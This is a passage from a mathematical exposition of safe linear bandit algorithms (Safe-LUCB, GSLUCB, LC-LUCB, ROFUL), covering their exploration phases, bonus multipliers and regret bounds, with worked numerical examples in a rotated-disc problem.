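This is the norm bound that certifies the first safe ball, applied to $Bx$ instead of $x$. In this model, the action set is convex and has the origin in its interior, so it always contains a small ball to explore. The origin is the known safe action, and its cost is zero, so its safety margin is $\Gamma = \tau$.

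From round $T'+1$ on, the algorithm runs UCB on the pessimistic set, which here consists of the actions with $\langle Bx, \hat\theta_t\rangle + \beta_t\|Bx\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le \tau$. Its estimates use all the data so far, including the random plays. On its own, this second phase would be plain optimism, which can get stuck, so the regret bound depends on the information gained from the random plays.

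They guarantee some information in every direction. The smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix $V_t$ measures how much the learner knows about the direction it has explored least. For random plays with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the average of $xx^\top$), the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, written $\lambda_-$, is the information that one play adds on average in the worst direction. Because the random plays are independent of one another, a standard inequality for sums of random matrices, the matrix Chernoff bound, shows that the total is unlikely to fall far below its average. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

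$$\lambda_{\min}(V_{T'+1}) \;\ge\; \lambda + \frac{\lambda_- T'}{2} \qquad \text{if } T' \ge \frac{8L^2}{\lambda_-}\log\frac{d}{\delta} .$$

Later plays can only add to the Gram matrix, so its smallest eigenvalue never falls, and the bound from the first phase holds for the rest of the run. Proving such a bound directly for the second phase would be hard, because each action there depends on earlier noise.

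In the disc, the learner can explore on the circle of radius 0.4. Then $\lambda_- = 0.4^2/2 = 0.08$, and the matrix bound applies after 530 rounds if $\delta = 0.01$. Drawing actions uniformly from the whole ball of radius 0.4 would halve $\lambda_-$, because many actions would be short.

### From the eigenvalue to the regret of safety

To bound the regret of safety, Amani and colleagues look for a certified action close to $x^*$. They take $x^*$ itself and shorten it to $\alpha x^*$. Let $w^* = \beta_t\|Bx^*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ be the width for the cost of $x^*$. Its estimated cost may be too high by $w^*$, and the pessimistic test adds another $w^*$, so the tested figure is at most $\tau + 2w^*$. Costs scale with length, which means that $\alpha x^*$ passes the test if

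$$\alpha = \frac{\tau}{\tau + 2w^*} .$$

The learner could have played $\alpha x^*$, so the optimistic reward of $x_t$ is at least the true reward of $\alpha x^*$. With mean rewards of at most 1, this gives

$$\text{regret of safety} \;\le\; 1 - \alpha \;\le\; \frac{2w^*}{\tau} \;\le\; \frac{2\beta_t\,\|B\|\,L}{\tau\,\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(V_t)}} .$$

The elliptical potential lemma bounds the widths of the actions that the learner plays, so it does not bound $w^*$, the width of $Bx^*$, a vector that the learner may never play or even come near. The smallest eigenvalue bounds the width of every vector, but the learner has to explore at random to make this bound useful.

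### When the best safe action has slack

How much exploration is needed depends on the slack at the optimum,

$$\Delta = \tau - \langle x^*, \mu^*\rangle .$$

Amani and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "safety gap". It is a property of the best safe action, unlike the safety margin $\Gamma$, which is a property of the known safe action.

If $\Delta$ is positive, $x^*$ passes the pessimistic test as soon as $2w^* \le \Delta$. From then on the regret of safety is at most zero and the ordinary UCB proof works again. Inserting the eigenvalue bound gives the exploration length

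$$T_\Delta = \frac{8L^2\|B\|^2\beta_T^2}{\lambda_-\Delta^2} - \frac{2\lambda}{\lambda_-},$$

or the minimum length for the matrix bound, if that is longer. With this choice of $T'$, the theorem says that with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; 2T' + 2\beta_T\sqrt{2d\,(T-T')\log\frac{2TL^2}{d(\lambda_-T' + 2\lambda)}} .$$

The $2T'$ term bounds the loss from exploration when mean rewards lie between −1 and 1. Since $\beta_T^2$ is logarithmic in $T$, so is the exploration length $T'$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ for a fixed slack $\Delta$. The learner must know $\Delta$, or a positive lower bound on it, to set $T'$.

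The exploration can still be long. For a million rounds with the constants used for the disc ($R = 0.1$, $\lambda = S = L = 1$, $\delta = 0.01$), a slack of 0.1 requires about 25,800 exploratory rounds and a slack of 0.05 about 103,000. A slack of 0.01 would require 2.6 million, more than the whole run. A smaller safety threshold also lengthens the exploration, because the exploratory actions must be shorter and so carry less information. If the exploration uses the largest sphere that the norm bound guarantees to be safe, $T_\Delta$ grows like $d^2\log T/(\tau^2\Delta^2)$, with the other constants fixed.

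Intersecting all the confidence ellipsoids up to the current round removes the logarithm. Once $x^*$ is certified, it stays certified, so the learner only has to explore until $x^*$ is first certified. In the example with slack 0.1, exploration takes about 24,000 rounds, regardless of the run's length. The overall rate is still $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes a convex action set, where positive slack means that the limit excludes no action better than $x^*$. The $\sqrt{T}$ bound therefore covers problems in which the best action overall is safe and the learner has to discover this, but not the disc, where the limit reduces the achievable reward.

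Positive slack is a more natural assumption with a finite list of arms, because the best safe arm will rarely be exactly at the safety limit. Amani and colleagues extend the algorithm to finite lists, which may change from round to round. In each exploratory round, at least one arm must be in the initial safe set, and random choices among such arms must cover every direction. The slack must also be positive in every round, and its smallest value determines how long the algorithm explores.

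### Where the two-thirds power comes from

With zero slack, no finite amount of exploration is sure to bring $x^*$ into the pessimistic set. The learner can only make the regret of safety small, and it pays for this in two ways. Exploration costs up to $2T'$. Afterwards the smallest eigenvalue is of order $T'$, so each remaining round can lose an amount of order $1/\sqrt{T'}$, or $T/\sqrt{T'}$ in total. More exploration raises the first cost and lowers the second. They are of the same order when

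$$T' = \frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad T' = T^{2/3},$$

and the regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$ too. With the constants and logarithms included, the exploration length is

$$T_0 = \left(\frac{\|B\|\,L\,\beta_T\,T}{\tau\sqrt{2\lambda_-}}\right)^{2/3}$$

and the regret is of order $T^{2/3}\log T$, again with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The estimation error adds only its usual $\sqrt{T}$ term. The proof never uses the slack, so the bound also holds when the slack is positive but unknown.

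In the disc with a million rounds, $T_0$ is about 46,600 and the regret bound is about 285,000, or 0.29 per round. Over a billion rounds, the per-round bound falls by a factor of about ten, to 0.03. If the regret bound grew as $\sqrt{T}$, the per-round bound would fall by a factor of about thirty. With a known slack of 0.1, the theorem for known slack gives a regret bound of about 67,000 over a million rounds.

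### Estimating the slack along the way

A learner that doesn't know its slack could explore for $T_0$ rounds, but much of that exploration is wasted if the slack is large. Amani and colleagues propose a variant called GSLUCB, which explores for at most $T_0$ rounds. After each exploratory play, it computes a lower confidence bound $\Delta_t$ on the slack and, if this is positive, the corresponding exploration length $T_{\Delta_t}$. It stops exploring once it has explored for that long. In the disc example with a million rounds, it would stop early only if it could establish a slack above about 0.074, because $T_{\Delta_t}$ is longer than $T_0$ for smaller values.

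The learner computes $\Delta_t$ by considering every reward vector in its ellipsoid, finding the action that would be the best safe one if that vector were true, and taking the smallest slack among these actions. This is hard to compute in general. Amani and colleagues give a workable version for a finite set of arms and use it in their simulations, where GSLUCB performs nearly as well as Safe-LUCB with known slack.

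GSLUCB has no regret proof of its own. The paper that introduced it states only that its worst-case regret clearly matches the $T^{2/3}$ rate of Safe-LUCB. A proof of the faster rate would have to handle an exploration phase whose stopping time depends on the data, but the paper's eigenvalue bound applies only to a phase of fixed length.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) drops the fixed exploration phase from the same model. Its algorithm, SCLUCB2, checks the smallest eigenvalue in every round and explores only while that eigenvalue is below $(2L\beta_t\|B\|/\Delta)^2$. Safe-LUCB explores to reach the same level, but relies on a guarantee that counts only half of the expected information. In the example with slack 0.1, SCLUCB2 would need about 13,000 exploratory rounds instead of 25,800, and fewer if its optimistic plays also explore.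 But SCLUCB2 requires $\Delta$ as an input, and its analysis leaves out zero slack.

### Why cost measurements matter

Later algorithms achieve $\sqrt{T}$ regret even when the best safe action lies on the limit, but they use a different model. In the safe Thompson sampling algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues and the UCB algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, the learner gets a noisy cost measurement after each play. The 2026 dosing algorithm of Dragazis and Pacchiano also needs this measurement whenever the dose is above zero.

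When the learner measures costs, the width for the cost of $x^*$ is $\beta_t\|x^*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, the same as the width for its reward. How much the learner must shorten $x^*$ is therefore tied to its uncertainty about the reward of $x^*$, so a fixed increase in the reward bonus can make up for it. Moradipari and colleagues point out that this is why their proof needs no lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. They also note that it isn't obvious how to get $\sqrt{T}$ regret from the proof for Safe-LUCB, even with cost measurements.

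In the 2019 model the two widths involve different vectors, $Bx^*$ and $x^*$. If the learner keeps playing in the direction of $x^*$ in the rotated disc, the width for the reward goes to zero while the width for the cost stays above $0.6\,\beta_t$. Their ratio grows without limit, so no fixed increase in the bonus is enough. The difficulty disappears when $B$ is the identity matrix, because cost and reward are then the same quantity. The threshold caps the reward, and each reward measurement also measures the cost. Moradipari and colleagues say their proof extends to this case. Pacchiano and colleagues say their rate carries over in special cases such as this one, with convex action sets, but not immediately to the general 2019 model.

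Amani and colleagues left open whether $T^{2/3}$ can be improved when the slack is zero. A rough calculation in the rotated disc suggests that for some matrices it can't. Let $p$ be the unit vector perpendicular to $x^*$. If the learner knows the component of $\theta^*$ along $p$ only to within $\eta$, the cost of $x^*$ is uncertain by $0.6\eta$. To stay safe, the learner must give up reward proportional to $\eta$ in every round, or order $\eta T$ over the run. To reach that accuracy, it must play actions whose squared components along $p$ add up to order $1/\eta^2$. But a safe action with component $s$ along $p$ earns at least $0.33s^2$ less than $x^*$, so this exploration loses order $1/\eta^2$ in reward. The larger of $\eta T$ and $1/\eta^2$ is smallest at $\eta = T^{-1/3}$, where both equal $T^{2/3}$. If the learner could measure costs, it could learn the cost of $x^*$ by playing actions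 close to $x^*$ and wouldn't need this exploration.

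## How does optimistic-pessimistic UCB recover square-root regret?

When the learner can measure costs, each play narrows the error bars on both reward and cost. Pacchiano and colleagues use this to get regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ without a separate exploration phase, even when the best safe action lies on the limit. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB ("Linear Constraint Linear UCB"), runs UCB on the pessimistic set, like the learner that got stuck in the disc. The only important change is that LC-LUCB multiplies the reward's uncertainty bonus by a constant $\alpha_r$ larger than 1 and leaves the error bar on the cost at its usual size.

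*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) introduced unequal error bars for a setting where the limit applied only to the average cost over the learner's random choice of action. A year earlier, Moradipari and colleagues had added extra exploration to Thompson sampling for the same reason. LC-LUCB uses unequal error bars under the stricter rule that every action must be safe. Pacchiano and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

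### The algorithm

At the start of round $t$, the learner sees the set of available actions, which must contain $x_0$ and be star-convex around it. The learner then does the following.

1. It estimates the reward vector and the cost vector from all earlier plays.
2. It forms the pessimistic set from the cost estimates and their error bars.
3. In this set it finds the action with the highest optimistic reward,
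$$U_t(x) = \langle x, \hat\theta_t\rangle + \alpha_r\,\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}},$$
which can be a hard computation even when the action set is convex.
4. It plays that action and records the reward and the cost.

The set of actions may change from round to round, so regret compares each chosen action with $x^*$, the best safe action of the same round. The proof still works because it compares actions only within a round and then sums the confidence widths using the elliptical potential lemma, which holds for any sequence of actions.

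The choice of $\alpha_r$ doesn't affect safety, because the learner always picks actions from the pessimistic set. Setting $\alpha_r$ too low might still lose a lot of reward.

### Using the known cost of the safe action

LC-LUCB knows $c_0$, the mean cost of $x_0$, so it doesn't have to estimate the cost vector in the direction of $x_0$. Write any action as $x = s\,x_0 + x^\perp$, where $x^\perp$ is perpendicular to $x_0$. Its mean cost is then

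$$\langle x, \mu^*\rangle = s\,c_0 + \langle x^\perp, \mu^*\rangle,$$

and the learner knows the first term exactly. After each play it subtracts that term from the measured cost and runs ridge regression on the perpendicular parts alone. This gives an estimate $\hat\mu_t^\perp$ and a pessimistic cost

$$P_t(x) = s\,c_0 + \langle x^\perp, \hat\mu_t^\perp\rangle + w_t(x).$$

The cost width $w_t(x)$ is the usual confidence width, computed from the parts of the actions perpendicular to $x_0$ and with $d-1$ in place of $d$. If $x_0$ is the origin, as in the disc, there is no direction to remove, so the learner estimates the whole cost vector as before.

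The perpendicular part of $x_0$ is zero, so $P_t(x_0) = c_0$ with no error bar, and $x_0$ is always in the pessimistic set. An ordinary estimate doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the known safe action in the disc were $(0.4, 0)$, with cost 0.32, instead of the origin. Before the first play, the ordinary estimate of its cost is zero with a width of 0.52, so its pessimistic cost is 0.52. This exceeds the threshold of 0.4, and the one action known to be safe would fail the test. A learner that uses the known cost knows that each unit of the first coordinate adds 0.8 to the cost, and only has to learn the effect of the second. In the first round it can certify $(0.5, 0)$, which is exactly on the limit, and also $(0.4, b)$ for any $b$ between −0.066 and 0.066.

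The extra knowledge also means that an action's cost width is never larger than its ordinary width $\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. Pacchiano and colleagues prove this by inverting the Gram matrix in blocks, but there is a shorter proof. The norm $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ is the maximum of $\langle x, v\rangle$ over all vectors $v$ with $\|v\|_{V_t} \le 1$. The corresponding norm for the cost is the maximum over only those $v$ that are perpendicular to $x_0$, so it can't be larger. The multiplier $\beta_t$ also doesn't grow when $d-1$ replaces $d$.

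### Shrinking the best safe action

The UCB proof requires the optimistic reward of the chosen action $x_t$ to be at least the true reward of $x^*$. This holds automatically if $x^*$ is in the pessimistic set.

Suppose instead that $x^*$ fails the pessimistic test, so that $P_t(x^*) > \tau$. Pull it towards the known safe action:

$$x_\gamma = \gamma\,x^* + (1-\gamma)\,x_0 .$$

Star-convexity guarantees that this mixture is an available action. Since $x_0$ has no error bar, the width of the mixture is exactly $\gamma$ times the width of $x^*$, and the pessimistic cost changes linearly along the segment:

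$$P_t(x_\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,c_0 + \gamma\,P_t(x^*) .$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is $c_0$, below the limit, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is above the limit. It equals $\tau$ at

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau - c_0}{P_t(x^*) - c_0} = \frac{\Gamma}{P_t(x^*) - c_0} .$$

Now write $w$ for the cost width of $x^*$. The true cost of $x^*$ is at most $\tau$. The estimate can be too high by at most $w$, and the pessimistic test adds another $w$, so $P_t(x^*) \le \tau + 2w$. Therefore

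$$\gamma \ \ge\ \frac{\Gamma}{\Gamma + 2w} .$$

The shrunk action is in the pessimistic set. It is very close to $x^*$ when the learner is nearly certain about the cost of $x^*$, and a wider gap between the cost of $x_0$ and the safety limit also brings it closer.

The proof uses this mixture only to show that the pessimistic set contains at least one action that looks good enough. LC-LUCB never computes the mixture, and couldn't, because $x^*$ is unknown.

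The Safe-LUCB analysis used the same kind of shrinking but relied on random exploration to make $w$ small. LC-LUCB instead raises the optimistic reward to cover the loss and does nothing extra to reduce $w$.

### How large the bonus must be

Let $D$ be the mean reward of $x^*$ minus that of $x_0$. Shrinking $x^*$ by the factor $\gamma$ lowers its true reward by $(1-\gamma)D$.

Against this stands the enlarged bonus. One part of the bonus, with multiplier 1, covers the possible error in the reward estimate. That leaves $\alpha_r - 1$ times the width of $x_\gamma$. Since the reward width of $x_\gamma$ is at least its cost width, which is $\gamma w$,

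$$U_t(x_\gamma) \ \ge\ \langle x^*, \theta^*\rangle \;-\; (1-\gamma)\,D \;+\; (\alpha_r - 1)\,\gamma\,w .$$

The bonus makes up for the shrinking if the last term is at least as large as the one before it. The bound on $\gamma$ can be rearranged to $1-\gamma \le \gamma\cdot 2w/\Gamma$, so the lost reward is at most $\gamma w \cdot 2D/\Gamma$. The repayment is $\gamma w \cdot (\alpha_r - 1)$. Both contain the factor $\gamma w$, which cancels, and the condition becomes

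$$\alpha_r \ \ge\ 1 + \frac{2D}{\Gamma} .$$

Because of this cancellation, the same $\alpha_r$ works in the first round and in the millionth. The learner doesn't know $D$, but if no mean reward exceeds 1, then $D$ is at most $1 - r_0$, where $r_0$ is the mean reward of $x_0$. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore set

$$\alpha_r = 1 + \frac{2(1-r_0)}{\Gamma} .$$

With this choice, $U_t(x_t) \ge U_t(x_\gamma) \ge \langle x^*, \theta^*\rangle$, so the term that Amani and colleagues call the regret of safety is never positive, even if $x^*$ is not in the pessimistic set.

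In the disc, $r_0 = 0$ and $\Gamma = 0.4$, so $\alpha_r = 6$. Some actions in the disc violate the theorem's assumption that mean rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, but the proof only requires the best safe reward to be at most 1. The following table shows the worst case, in which the estimated cost of $x^*$ is too high by its full width.

| Cost width of $x^*$ | Shrink factor $\gamma$ | Reward lost by shrinking | Reward repaid by the bonus |
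|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.041 | 0.048 |

At a confidence width of 0.1, the learner may have to give up a third of the distance from $x_0$ to $x^*$, and at 0.01 only a twentieth. The added optimism is always a little larger than the lost reward because the formula for $\alpha_r$ allows for a best safe reward of 1, while the true value is 0.870. A learner that knew this value could use $\alpha_r = 5.35$.

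### The regret bound

The rest of the proof is the same as for an ordinary linear bandit, with a larger constant. In each round

$$\langle x^* - x_t, \theta^*\rangle \ \le\ U_t(x_t) - \langle x_t, \theta^*\rangle \ \le\ (\alpha_r + 1)\,\beta_t\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

The learner loses at most $\alpha_r + 1$ times the width of the action it played, which is 7 widths in the disc and 2 in a bandit without a limit. For actions of length at most 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the elliptical potential lemma then gives

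$$\text{Regret}(T) \ \le\ \left(1 + \frac{1-r_0}{\Gamma}\right)\cdot 2\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)} .$$

This bound holds whenever both ellipsoids contain their true vectors in every round, which happens with probability at least $1-2\delta$ if each fails with probability at most $\delta$. Everything after the bracket is the bound for the ordinary linear bandit, so in this analysis the safety constraint only multiplies that bound by $1 + (1-r_0)/\Gamma$. The regret is therefore of order $(1 + (1-r_0)/\Gamma)\,d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors.

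The theorem printed by Pacchiano and colleagues has $\alpha_r$ where this bound has $\alpha_r + 1$. The extra 1 is needed because the reward estimate may be too high by one ordinary width, in addition to the bonus. Their 2020 theorem includes the extra 1, and the difference doesn't affect the order of the regret.

For the disc the multiplier is 3.5. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is about 6,230, which is less than the 8,700 the learner would lose by always playing $x_0$ but more than the 3,700 it would lose by always playing $(0.5, 0)$. The bound falls below the loss from always playing $(0.5, 0)$ only after about 33,000 rounds. Over a million rounds it is about 81,500, or 0.08 per round, and over a billion rounds it is 0.0034 per round. For Safe-LUCB with zero slack, which does not receive cost measurements, the corresponding per-round bounds were 0.29 and 0.03.

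### Why the square root survives

Caution lowers the learner's reward only where it is uncertain about the constraint, and playing there reduces that uncertainty. The learner doesn't have to schedule any exploration. If $x^*$ still has a wide error bar, its shrunk version has a high optimistic reward, so the learner plays either that action or one whose optimistic reward is even higher. As in an ordinary linear bandit, it can then lose much reward only if the action it plays has a wide error bar, and playing that action narrows the error bar.

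The stuck learner in the disc shows how the larger bonus changes behaviour. Its estimates were $(0.994, 0)$ for the reward vector and $(0.795, 0)$ for the cost vector. On the edge of the pessimistic set, the width $w$ of an action $(a, b)$ satisfies $0.795a + w = 0.4$. With bonus multiplier $\alpha$ its optimistic reward is therefore

$$0.994a + \alpha w \;=\; 0.4\alpha + (0.994 - 0.795\alpha)\,a .$$

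For $\alpha = 1$ the coefficient of $a$ is positive, so the learner stayed on the axis. Above $\alpha = 1.25$ it is negative, so the learner uses the room under the limit for the most uncertain actions, which are those with a large second coordinate.

With $\alpha_r = 6$, the learner leaves the axis in the next round and plays $(-0.744, 0.668)$ or $(-0.744, -0.668)$, which it ranks equally. Both are safe, but either gives a reward of −0.744, which is worse than doing nothing and 1.61 below the reward of $x^*$. The enlarged bonus makes the learner try some clearly bad actions because its estimates for them are uncertain, and this leads to the larger constant in the regret bound. Such rounds are rare because, by the elliptical potential lemma, at most 317 out of 10,000 rounds can have a confidence width above 0.5.

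A multiplier just above 1.25 would also have moved the learner off the axis in this example. The proof requires a multiplier of 6 to cover every problem with $r_0 = 0$ and $\Gamma = 0.4$, including those where reward and cost are more closely opposed than here. LC-LUCB keeps the multiplier at 6 for the whole run, even if $x^*$ is well below the limit and enters the pessimistic set early.

### What the ratio of shortfall to margin means

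When $x^*$ lies on the limit, moving from $x^*$ to $x_0$ reduces the reward by $D$ and the cost by $\Gamma$, so the learner loses $D/\Gamma$ in reward for each unit of cost it removes along this path. In the disc this rate is $0.870/0.4 \approx 2.17$. To be sure of passing the pessimistic test, the learner may have to lower the cost of $x^*$ by up to $2w$, which reduces the reward by up to $2wD/\Gamma$. LC-LUCB adds this amount to the bonus.

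A problem is therefore hard when the safe action earns little and is close to the limit. If a company's current policy has $r_0 = 0.9$ and $\Gamma = 0.1$, the multiplier $1 + (1-r_0)/\Gamma$ is 2. With $r_0 = 0.5$ and the same margin it is 6, and with $r_0 = 0.5$ and $\Gamma = 0.01$ it is 51. Pacchiano and colleagues mistakenly write in one sentence that learning gets harder as the ratio $(1-r_0)/\Gamma$ gets smaller. Their theorem shows that the bound grows with the ratio, though not that other algorithms must incur the same factor.

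The 2020 version of the algorithm set $\alpha_r = 1 + 2/\Gamma$ regardless of the safe action's reward. For $r_0 = 0.9$ and $\Gamma = 0.1$, $\alpha_r$ is 21, compared with 3 for LC-LUCB, and the regret bound is 5.5 times as large. The improvement matters most for a company or hospital whose current practice is already good, because the learner then loses little reward by staying close to it.

A safe action with a higher reward doesn't always improve the guarantee, though. Suppose the learner in the disc also knows that the point halfway between the origin and $x^*$ is safe, and uses it as $x_0$. This halves both the shortfall and the margin, so the exchange rate is still 2.17. But $1 - r_0$ only falls from 1 to 0.565, so $(1-r_0)/\Gamma$ rises from 2.5 to 2.83. A learner with several known safe actions gets the best bound from the one with the smallest $(1-r_0)/\Gamma$, which needn't be the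 one with the highest reward.

So far reward and cost have had the same noise level and the same bound $S$. This is only for simplicity, and the argument works just as well with separate multipliers $\beta_t^r$ for the reward and $\beta_t^c$ for the cost. The learner then uses a bonus of $\beta_t^r + 2\beta_t^c(1-r_0)/\Gamma$ times the norm of the action, and the regret is at most

$$2\left(\beta_T^r + \frac{1-r_0}{\Gamma}\,\beta_T^c\right)\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)} .$$

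The first term is the regret due to not knowing the rewards, and the second is the regret due to not knowing the costs, converted into reward. The units of cost don't matter, because measuring costs in units half as large doubles both $\beta_T^c$ and $\Gamma$. More precise cost measurements reduce the second term, but more precise reward measurements don't affect it.

### When the safe action's reward and cost are unknown

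To set $\alpha_r$, the learner needs the ratio $(1-r_0)/\Gamma$ or an upper bound on it. If it doesn't know $r_0$ and $c_0$, it can use the warm-up with $x_0$ to estimate $1-r_0$ and $\Gamma$, each with an error of at most half the true value. The true ratio is then at most three times the estimated one, so setting $\alpha_r$ to 1 plus six times the estimated ratio is always enough. The estimated ratio may itself be up to three times too large, in which case the added part of the bonus is nine times what is needed.

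The learner must also estimate the cost vector in all directions, now including that of $x_0$, using the warm-up measurements as its first data. The estimated cost of the safe action $x_0$ then has an error bar, and the shrinking argument works only if that error bar is small compared with the margin. Otherwise the estimates might not certify that $x_0$, the point towards which the proof shrinks $x^*$, is safe.

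### Several constraints

A notification policy might have to limit complaints as well as opt-outs. With $m$ constraints, the learner measures $m$ costs after each play, each with its own unknown vector $\mu^{(i)}$ and threshold $\tau_i$. LC-LUCB estimates each vector separately and admits an action to the pessimistic set only if it passes the test for every constraint.

The known safe action now has a margin $\Gamma_i = \tau_i - c_0^{(i)}$ for each constraint, and all of them must be positive. The proof shrinks $x^*$ until it passes the last of the tests. For constraint $i$ alone, a factor of $\Gamma_i/(\Gamma_i + 2w)$ is always enough. This expression is smallest for the constraint with the smallest margin, so

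$$\gamma \ \ge\ \frac{\Gamma_{\min}}{\Gamma_{\min} + 2w}, \qquad \Gamma_{\min} = \min_i \Gamma_i .$$

The rest is the same as before. The learner sets $\alpha_r = 1 + 2(1-r_0)/\Gamma_{\min}$, and the regret bound is the earlier one with $\Gamma_{\min}$ in place of $\Gamma$.

The number of constraints $m$ hardly affects regret by itself, because one shrunk action satisfies all of them and the learner loses reward to the shrinking only once. But $m+1$ confidence ellipsoids must hold at the same time, instead of two with a single constraint, so each needs a smaller failure probability. In the disc over 10,000 rounds, going from one constraint to ten with the same total failure probability would raise $\beta_T$ by about 2 per cent.

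The smallest margin can greatly affect the regret bound, even if it belongs to a constraint that has no effect on the best action. If we also require the second coordinate of actions in the disc to be at most 0.1, the best safe action stays the same, because its second coordinate is −0.493, well below the new limit. But the origin's margin for this constraint is only 0.1, so the multiplier in the regret bound rises from 3.5 to 11. The new constraint can't keep $x^*$ out of the pessimistic set once the width of $x^*$ is below about 0.3, but this isn't known in advance, so LC-LUCB sets its bonus for the worst case.

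*Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) has the same factor, with the smallest margin and the true reward shortfall, but its quantum access to the measurements makes the regret grow only like a power of $\log T$.

### From single rounds to longer tasks

The argument also applies to reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) studies tasks that last $H$ steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step and a limit on the mean cost of every action. For example, a driving task might reward a car for arriving quickly, while requiring every manoeuvre on the way to be safe. An action's features now depend on the current state as well.

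Their algorithm maximises an optimistic estimate of all the reward still to come, over a pessimistic set of actions, and its bonus multiplier is

$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{2H}{\Gamma} .$$

The factor $H$ appears because the learner may now lose more than the reward of one step by shrinking an action. A slightly more cautious action might lead to a worse state, and the learner can lose at most $H$, the whole reward of the task. For $H = 1$, the formula gives $1 + 2/\Gamma$, the multiplier of the 2020 bandit algorithm.

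The known safe action may differ from state to state, since braking is safe in some traffic and dangerous in other traffic. The learner therefore removes a different known direction from its cost estimate in each state, and the regret bound uses the smallest margin over all states and steps. The bound is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, where $T$ is the total number of actions across all tasks. Apart from $\kappa$, this is the same rate as that of the algorithm without safety constraints that this one builds on.

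## What changes if the learner picks a direction first and a safe length afterwards?

A learner can do without LC-LUCB's enlarged reward bonus if it chooses the direction of an action first and the length afterwards.

Suppose that $x_0$ is the origin and that the best safe action $x^*$ has a positive reward. Then $x^*$ lies as far out along its ray as the safety limit and the action set allow, because a longer action in the same direction would earn proportionally more. Each direction therefore has its own best length, which in the disc is 0.5 along $(1, 0)$ and 1 along $(0.870, -0.493)$. The hard part is choosing the direction, because the learner then only has to go as far along it as it safely can.

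A learner that knows the mean reward and cost of some other action $x_0$ can use it in place of the origin by subtracting $x_0$ from every action. The threshold then becomes the safety margin $\Gamma$, and a direction means a direction away from $x_0$. In the rest of this section, $x_0$ is the origin, so $\Gamma = \tau$.

### ROFUL

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh built an algorithm on this observation called ROFUL ("Restrained Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty for Linear bandits"). They presented it in the 2023 paper *Exploiting Problem Geometry in Safe Linear Bandits* and published the paper's final version in 2024 as *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*.

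Besides the pessimistic set, ROFUL uses an optimistic set, which contains the actions whose estimated cost *minus* confidence width is at most $\tau$. These are all the actions that might still be safe given the data. In each round, the learner first looks for the action in the optimistic set with the highest optimistic reward:

$$\tilde x_t = \arg\max_{x \text{ in the optimistic set}} \ \langle x, \hat\theta_t\rangle + \beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

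The learner first chooses an action $\tilde x_t$ using the ordinary bonus, without enlarging it. This action may well be unsafe, so the learner keeps only its direction and plays $x_t = \gamma_t \tilde x_t$. Here $\gamma_t$ is the largest fraction, up to 1, for which $x_t$ is in the pessimistic set or has length at most $\tau/S$, since either condition certifies that $x_t$ is safe.

Finding $\tilde x_t$ is hard in general because the optimistic set may not be convex. If there are only finitely many directions, the learner can find the farthest point of the optimistic set in each direction and compare these points.

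### One round in the disc

Take the disc with $\tau = 0.4$ and suppose that after some rounds the estimates are

$$\hat\theta_t = (0.98,\ 0.05), \qquad \hat\mu_t = (0.75,\ 0.62),$$

with a confidence width of 0.1 for every action of length 1. These numbers are invented for the illustration, but the true vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ do lie within the error bars.

An action of length 1 belongs to the optimistic set if its estimated cost is at most 0.5. Of these actions, $\tilde x_t = (0.943, -0.334)$ has the highest optimistic reward, and its estimated cost is exactly 0.5. Its pessimistic cost is 0.6, so the learner can certify $0.4/0.6$, or two thirds, of its length as safe. The norm bound would allow a length of only 0.4. The learner therefore plays $(0.628, -0.223)$, which has a true cost of 0.369 and a true reward of 0.628.

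At full length, $\tilde x_t$ would have had a true cost of 0.554, well over the limit. Its reward would have been 0.943, which is 0.07 more than $x^*$ earns, because the learner was too optimistic about safety. Shortening the action lowers the reward by 0.31, so the learner earns 0.24 less than $x^*$.

With the same estimates, LC-LUCB would choose $(0.844, -0.537)$ and lose only 0.03. ROFUL does better for the learner that had played $(0.4, 0)$ a thousand times and had no information about the second coordinate. LC-LUCB's next action there had a reward of −0.744. ROFUL picks one of the directions $(0.561, \pm 0.828)$, which it ranks equally, and the norm bound certifies a greater length as safe than the pessimistic set does. It plays $(0.224, \pm 0.331)$, which earns 0.224 and is safe with either sign. So ROFUL also leaves the axis on which plain optimism got stuck, without a larger bonus.

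### Why the ordinary bonus is enough

LC-LUCB needs its larger bonus because the pessimistic set usually excludes $x^*$. The optimistic set contains $x^*$ whenever the error bars hold. The optimistic reward of $\tilde x_t$ is then at least the true reward of $x^*$, and the loss splits into two parts:

$$\langle x^* - x_t, \theta^*\rangle = \langle x^* - \tilde x_t, \theta^*\rangle + (1-\gamma_t)\,\langle \tilde x_t, \theta^*\rangle .$$

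Write $\tilde w_t$ for the confidence width of $\tilde x_t$ and $w_t = \gamma_t \tilde w_t$ for that of the action played. The first part is at most $2\tilde w_t$, as in any linear bandit. For the second, $\tilde x_t$ is in the optimistic set, so its pessimistic cost is at most $\tau + 2\tilde w_t$. The shrinking argument from the analysis of LC-LUCB then gives

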